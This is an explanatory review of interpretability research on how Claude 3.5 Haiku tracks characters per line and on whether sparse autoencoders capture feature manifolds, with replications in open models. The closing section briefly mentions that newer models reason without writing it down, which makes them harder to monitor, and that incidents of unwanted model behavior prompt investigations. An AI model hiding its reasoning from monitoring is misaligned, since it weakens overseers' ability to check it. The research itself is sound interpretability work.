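One such head can't measure the distance alone. The first head in the study, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. Haiku has several of these boundary heads in the same layer, each with its own offset. The first head's output varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. The team repeated its two interventions on this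 plane. Removing the plane had a large effect only on newlines, and swapping in a different number of characters remaining changed the prediction in the "aluminum" prompt.

### Deciding whether the word fits

If a line has room for 50 characters and 42 are used, a next word that needs ten will not fit. About a third of the way through the model, some dictionary features respond when the end of the line is near, regardless of the next word. Later features respond only if the likely next word is too long, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others respond when the word just fits, and they lower that probability.

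At about 90% of the model's depth, the average activations for characters remaining and for the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, which makes the two quantities easy to compare. On a graph with characters remaining on one axis and word length on the other, "aluminum" is at (8, 10) and "tin" is at (8, 4). A diagonal line separates all the words that fit from those that don't.

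Gurnee and colleagues applied the corresponding flat boundary from the averages to real text, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. This means that a random case where the line should break outscored a random case where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's own estimates of the next word. This result is weaker evidence than the interventions on earlier steps, because it shows that the answer is easy to read off at this point but not that the model reads it this way. They also think part of the mechanism is missing here, because many words consist of several tokens.

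### How attention heads build the count

The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers, which affect it about four times as much as the MLPs do. The study gives a simple version with one head. By default, the head puts all its attention on the previous newline, where its output is zero. Each later token takes a fixed share of the attention, say 5%, and contributes a vector in one direction whose length is proportional to the token's number of characters, so the sum grows with the character count. At 5% per token, the scheme breaks down after 20 tokens, when no attention is left on the newline. It also produces a straight ray rather than a curve.

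Haiku's heads work in a similar way but divide up the range. One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate toward 5 to 20 characters and away from 30 to 80. After that, it pushes the estimate toward 40, which is about eight tokens of five characters each. It then adjusts for the length of the tokens it attends to, lowering the estimate if they are short and raising it if they are long.

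Other heads switch at different points. Each layer 0 head writes along roughly one ray, and the curve appears only in the sum. Several heads are necessary because a head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and can't bend much more than they do. Layer 1 heads can also use the estimate from layer 0, so their outputs are already curved and they sharpen the result. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. (These figures come from choosing the best-matching of the 150 probes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.985 above.)

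### An illusion made from two characters

The team also used the mechanism to find inputs that mislead the model. They looked at what else the counting heads do in ordinary text and found that some attend to the string "@@" as they would to a newline. In git diffs, which list changes to code, this string marks a place where a line count might sensibly restart. The team put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. This split the heads' attention between the newline and the "@@" and disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79.

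The team tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places to see whether any odd string would have this effect. Most lowered the probability of a newline moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these also came from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Sequences that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. The illusion also worked when the team asked Haiku directly to compare the lengths of two lines. These results are good evidence for the account of the heads, since the team found "@@" by studying the heads before testing its effect on the prediction.

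The study shows how Haiku measures the length of each earlier line but not how it combines those lengths into one width, which could be the longest line so far or a running average. It also doesn't cover how the model handles uncertainty about its count, documents whose line width changes, or several plausible next words of different lengths.

### Results in open models

In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Most of the newer models can predict where the newlines go. Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78% of them correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 64% and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 20%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the cause is differences in training data.

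The stronger models also have smooth curves ordered by count, and public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B contain features that each peak at a particular position. But the details differ from Haiku's:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 0.985 | 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.36 in GPT-2 |
| Layer | After layer 1 | Best layer between 3 and 18 |
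| Variance along the curve | 95% in six components | 94% to 98% in three components, except in GPT-2 (79%) |

The experiment's design may explain some of the difference. Every line had the same width limit, so the number of characters used also fixed the number remaining, and probing could not separate the two. Haiku computes the number remaining later than the number used, so the open models' later layers might partly reflect the number remaining. Sinii and Balagansky also note that their probes show only correlation. They found evidence of the curve in other models but didn't test whether attention heads rotate it.

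*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) tested four other ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. The models represented a quantity as a one-dimensional curve with tiling when they could compute it locally from a token's identity. When the quantity required combining information across positions or extracting meaning, the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent. Character counting in Haiku doesn't fit this division well, since it adds up lengths across many tokens and still produces a clean curve. For indentation, rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3 4B than in the Gemma models. Qwen's rotating heads kept indentation values in order but mostly did not do so for the size of numbers.

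## Whether a sparse dictionary gives an adequate account of a manifold

Researchers can describe Haiku's representation of character count either as ten dictionary features or as one curve. They disagree about which description is more basic and how well a dictionary finds such curves.

### Duality and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues call the feature and geometric descriptions dual because both describe the same object. In the feature description, the count depends on which features are active and how strongly, while in the geometric description it depends on the position along the curve. A boundary head's computation can also be described in both ways, either as linking count features to width features through a table of connection strengths or as rotating one curve onto another.

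Describing the computation in terms of features is accurate but needlessly complicated. If the line width also had ten features, the table for one boundary head would have 100 entries, one for each pair of features, while the geometric description needs only a rotation and its offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax".

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* still argues that the dictionary was needed. Early in the project, the team used only probes and activation swaps and made little progress. They probed for a single direction, didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, and didn't expect to find the width only on newline tokens. With the dictionary, they found the right variables without having to specify them in advance.

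But the dictionary wasn't enough on its own either. The team found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text wrapped at known widths. Drawing the curve also required knowing the variable, which is easy for a count but hard for most concepts. For the more semantic steps, such as predicting the next word, the team relied on features alone.

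In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, say they want future methods to treat geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability. They accept that an SAE with low reconstruction error must preserve a manifold's geometry somewhere in its codes, but they object that the geometry may be spread over so many entries that nobody could see it by inspecting them one at a time.

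They model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold, with only a few manifolds present at once. If every manifold is a single ray, the model reduces to the 2022 definition of a linear representation. They treat the model as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

### Whether larger dictionaries cut a manifold more finely

Researchers train larger dictionaries hoping to capture features that smaller ones missed, but if the data contain manifolds, the new entries might instead divide those manifolds into ever finer tiles. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath work out when this would happen. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of entries among features. One entry is enough for an ordinary feature, but the error on a manifold may keep falling slowly as it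 gets more entries.

Suppose the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, and the error on a manifold with *n* entries falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup>. The benefit of the *n*-th manifold entry then falls as *n*<sup>−(1+β)</sup>, and the benefit of an entry for the *n*-th ordinary feature falls as *n*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>. If β is smaller than α, the benefit of manifold entries falls more slowly, so most entries in a very large dictionary go to the manifold. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million entries captured only 3 million features.

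If every feature is a manifold and β is below α, the number of features found grows as N<sup>(1+β)/(1+α)</sup>, where N is the number of dictionary entries. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, making the dictionary 100 times larger would increase the number of features found by a factor of only about 29. If β is above α, the number found grows in proportion to N.

Nobody knows α or β for a real model, and the three researchers leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. One of their experiments is reassuring. SAEs used dozens of entries to tile a plain circle, but they stopped improving early and didn't tile the shape when the distance from the origin also varied, from 0.5 to 2. This is probably because each entry in these SAEs applies a threshold to a dot product. A point 60 degrees off an entry's direction and twice as far out gives the same dot product as a point straight along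 it, so a threshold can't pick out a narrow range of angles at every strength (distance from the origin). Real feature manifolds also vary in strength, by Olah's definition.

The result may not carry over to TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active entries for each input. Their entries compete, so they can divide a space by angle. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern for the days of the week.

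There is also a theoretical reason to expect splitting to continue. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an idealized dictionary with no encoder. As in the example of the French contract, one entry pointing straight at a data point gives a lower loss than two that add up to it. In a wide enough dictionary, every ray that contains data can therefore have its own entry, shared by points that differ only in strength. The argument shows which dictionaries have a lower loss, but not how close an SAE of realistic size gets to them.

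Anthropic has direct evidence from one manifold, which represents character count. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes and found that their features cover very similar ranges of counts, including the wider ranges at higher counts. They call this tiling "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, since the count can't go lower. They conclude that the problem Michaud and colleagues feared doesn't seem to occur on this manifold.

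They did see another kind of splitting. Three features were all active at character counts between about 20 and 45. One responded at every line width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly close to the line's limit. These features divide the tiles by a second variable without making them narrower along the curve. The distinction is probably real, because Haiku does compute the distance to the limit. But if every tile split in three, the ten features would become thirty, so the complexity tax can rise even when the tiling gets no finer.

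*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports stability on a larger scale, in two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. However, the paper counted directions as a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, and neighboring tiles on a finely divided curve can be that similar, so a narrower or shifted tile could count as the same feature. In one example, a feature for words beginning with "a" split in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest. This pattern disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many entries per input as the largest ones, so some splitting may come from too strict a limit on active entries.

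### Whether a few entries can hold a whole manifold

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of entries, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, reconstructs every point on it. For the circle of days, this would mean two perpendicular entries, both used throughout the week, with a constant offset to keep their strengths from going negative. In *shattering*, different regions have almost entirely separate entries, such as one for each day. In *dilution*, many entries overlap and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

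An ideal sparse decoder can provably capture a manifold if three conditions hold. The dictionary must contain *k* entries that span the *k*-dimensional subspace containing the manifold, the reconstruction error must be low, and the cosine similarity between any two entries must be below 1/(2*k* − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle, where *k* is 2, and 1/11, or about 0.09, for a manifold in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count. In a dictionary that already tiles its manifolds, neighboring entries are usually more similar than that, so the guarantee does not apply.

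The team then tested real SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true manifolds. They made 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed these at random orientations in a space of 128 dimensions, added up a few at a time with some noise, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on the sums. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when they could use about four entries per input. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted. A real model presumably has manifolds of many different dimensions, so one setting is unlikely to suit them all.

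For the test on a language model, the team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, and the team analyzed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, such as temperature, colors or years, they picked the most useful entries one by one and measured how much of the manifold they could reconstruct. On average, the reconstruction kept improving even when the number of entries was well above the manifold's number of dimensions. None of the SAE types solved this problem, and the team concludes that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

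Most of the SAEs represented years with entries for the decade and entries for the last digit. Each last-digit entry became active every ten years, so it was not a patch of a curve. The types of SAE also divided the days of the week differently, some with flat boundaries and others by angle. This weakens the case for a canonical tiling, since Gurnee and colleagues compared different sizes of one type of dictionary, and another type might have divided the character count in other places.

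A dictionary can fail the test for capture and still be useful. Haiku's ten count features fail it too, because the curve occupies only six dimensions. But they reconstruct the curve with only slight kinks, and the team found the curve through them. The dilution in Llama is a bigger problem for someone who inspects entries one at a time than for someone who already knows which entries belong together.

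### Finding manifolds without knowing the variable

Engels and colleagues grouped entries by the similarity of their directions, which was enough to find the circles of days and months. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method can miss manifolds, because the entries that capture a manifold may be perpendicular to one another, and tiles from distant parts of a curve need not have similar directions. They instead look at which entries are active on the same inputs. Simple counts of these shared activations are misleading, because an entry that is active on almost every input will overlap with all the others.

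To correct for this, they use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if entry *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive entries a probability proportional to

exp(Σ J<sub>ij</sub>s<sub>i</sub>s<sub>j</sub> + Σ h<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>)

The first sum runs over pairs of entries and the second over single entries. h<sub>i</sub> accounts for how often entry *i* is active overall. The coupling J<sub>ij</sub> measures how entries *i* and *j* are related after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The method therefore groups entries with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.

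Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four other measures on nine dictionary entries, the top three each for colors, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three groups clearly, but the similarity of the entries' directions did not. However, nine entries is a very small test, and a simpler measure, the probability that one entry is active given that another is, did about as well as the couplings.

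The method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colors and political bias when applied to a whole SAE. It also found one the team hadn't been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. But the team calls such recovery unreliable, because many dictionary entries respond to a mixture of things, which makes the groups less distinct. They regard the method as a workaround until better ones exist, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* mentions that new architectures for the task are in development.

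An alternative is to build the groups in from the start with a block-sparse dictionary, whose entries are small groups of directions, each penalized as a whole. In the simplest version, the penalty is the length of the group's contribution, which is 1 everywhere on a circle of radius 1. With an ordinary SAE that has two perpendicular entries, the penalty at the point midway between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.901 + 0.434 = 1.335, so a new entry pointing there would lower it. The block-sparse version removes this reason to tile the circle, though the researcher has to choose the group size. *Structuring Sparsity* used such groups to study InceptionV1's curve detectors.

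A more radical proposal is to do without a learned dictionary. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons with seemingly unrelated functions, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function (counting positive and negative activations separately). If so, researchers could study neurons directly, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues propose in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026).

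### Steering along a manifold

Knowing the shape of a manifold is useful for steering. In the example of the week, adding Wednesday's vector to Tuesday's gives a point only halfway between the two days, at 1.8 times the normal strength. Adding more of Wednesday's vector moves the point closer to Wednesday's angle but raises the strength even further above normal. Staying on the circle requires removing Tuesday's vector at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single SAE entries is often ineffective or brittle.

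Researchers tried an alternative in Llama. They averaged the activations for each value of a variable, such as all the tokens for "Wednesday", and moved activations gradually from one average to another. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, for instance when it described a temperature in words or named the color for a numerical color code. This is good evidence that the model uses these regions of activation space, but weaker evidence for a continuous manifold, because blending two separate directions could also produce a smooth change.

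### Anthropic's work since the counting study

Anthropic's researchers have continued to work with dictionary features. Their May 2026 update includes a post on using features' downstream connections to predict which ones will steer a model's behavior. One of the post's authors, Isaac Kauvar, also worked on the counting study. The June update has a post on the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, a new SAE variant.

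In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has moved toward work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Another is that incidents of unwanted behavior have created a need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Such investigations often look for one concept or cause, so a true but overcomplicated description may be good enough. The complexity tax is a greater obstacle to the older goal of understanding a whole model.
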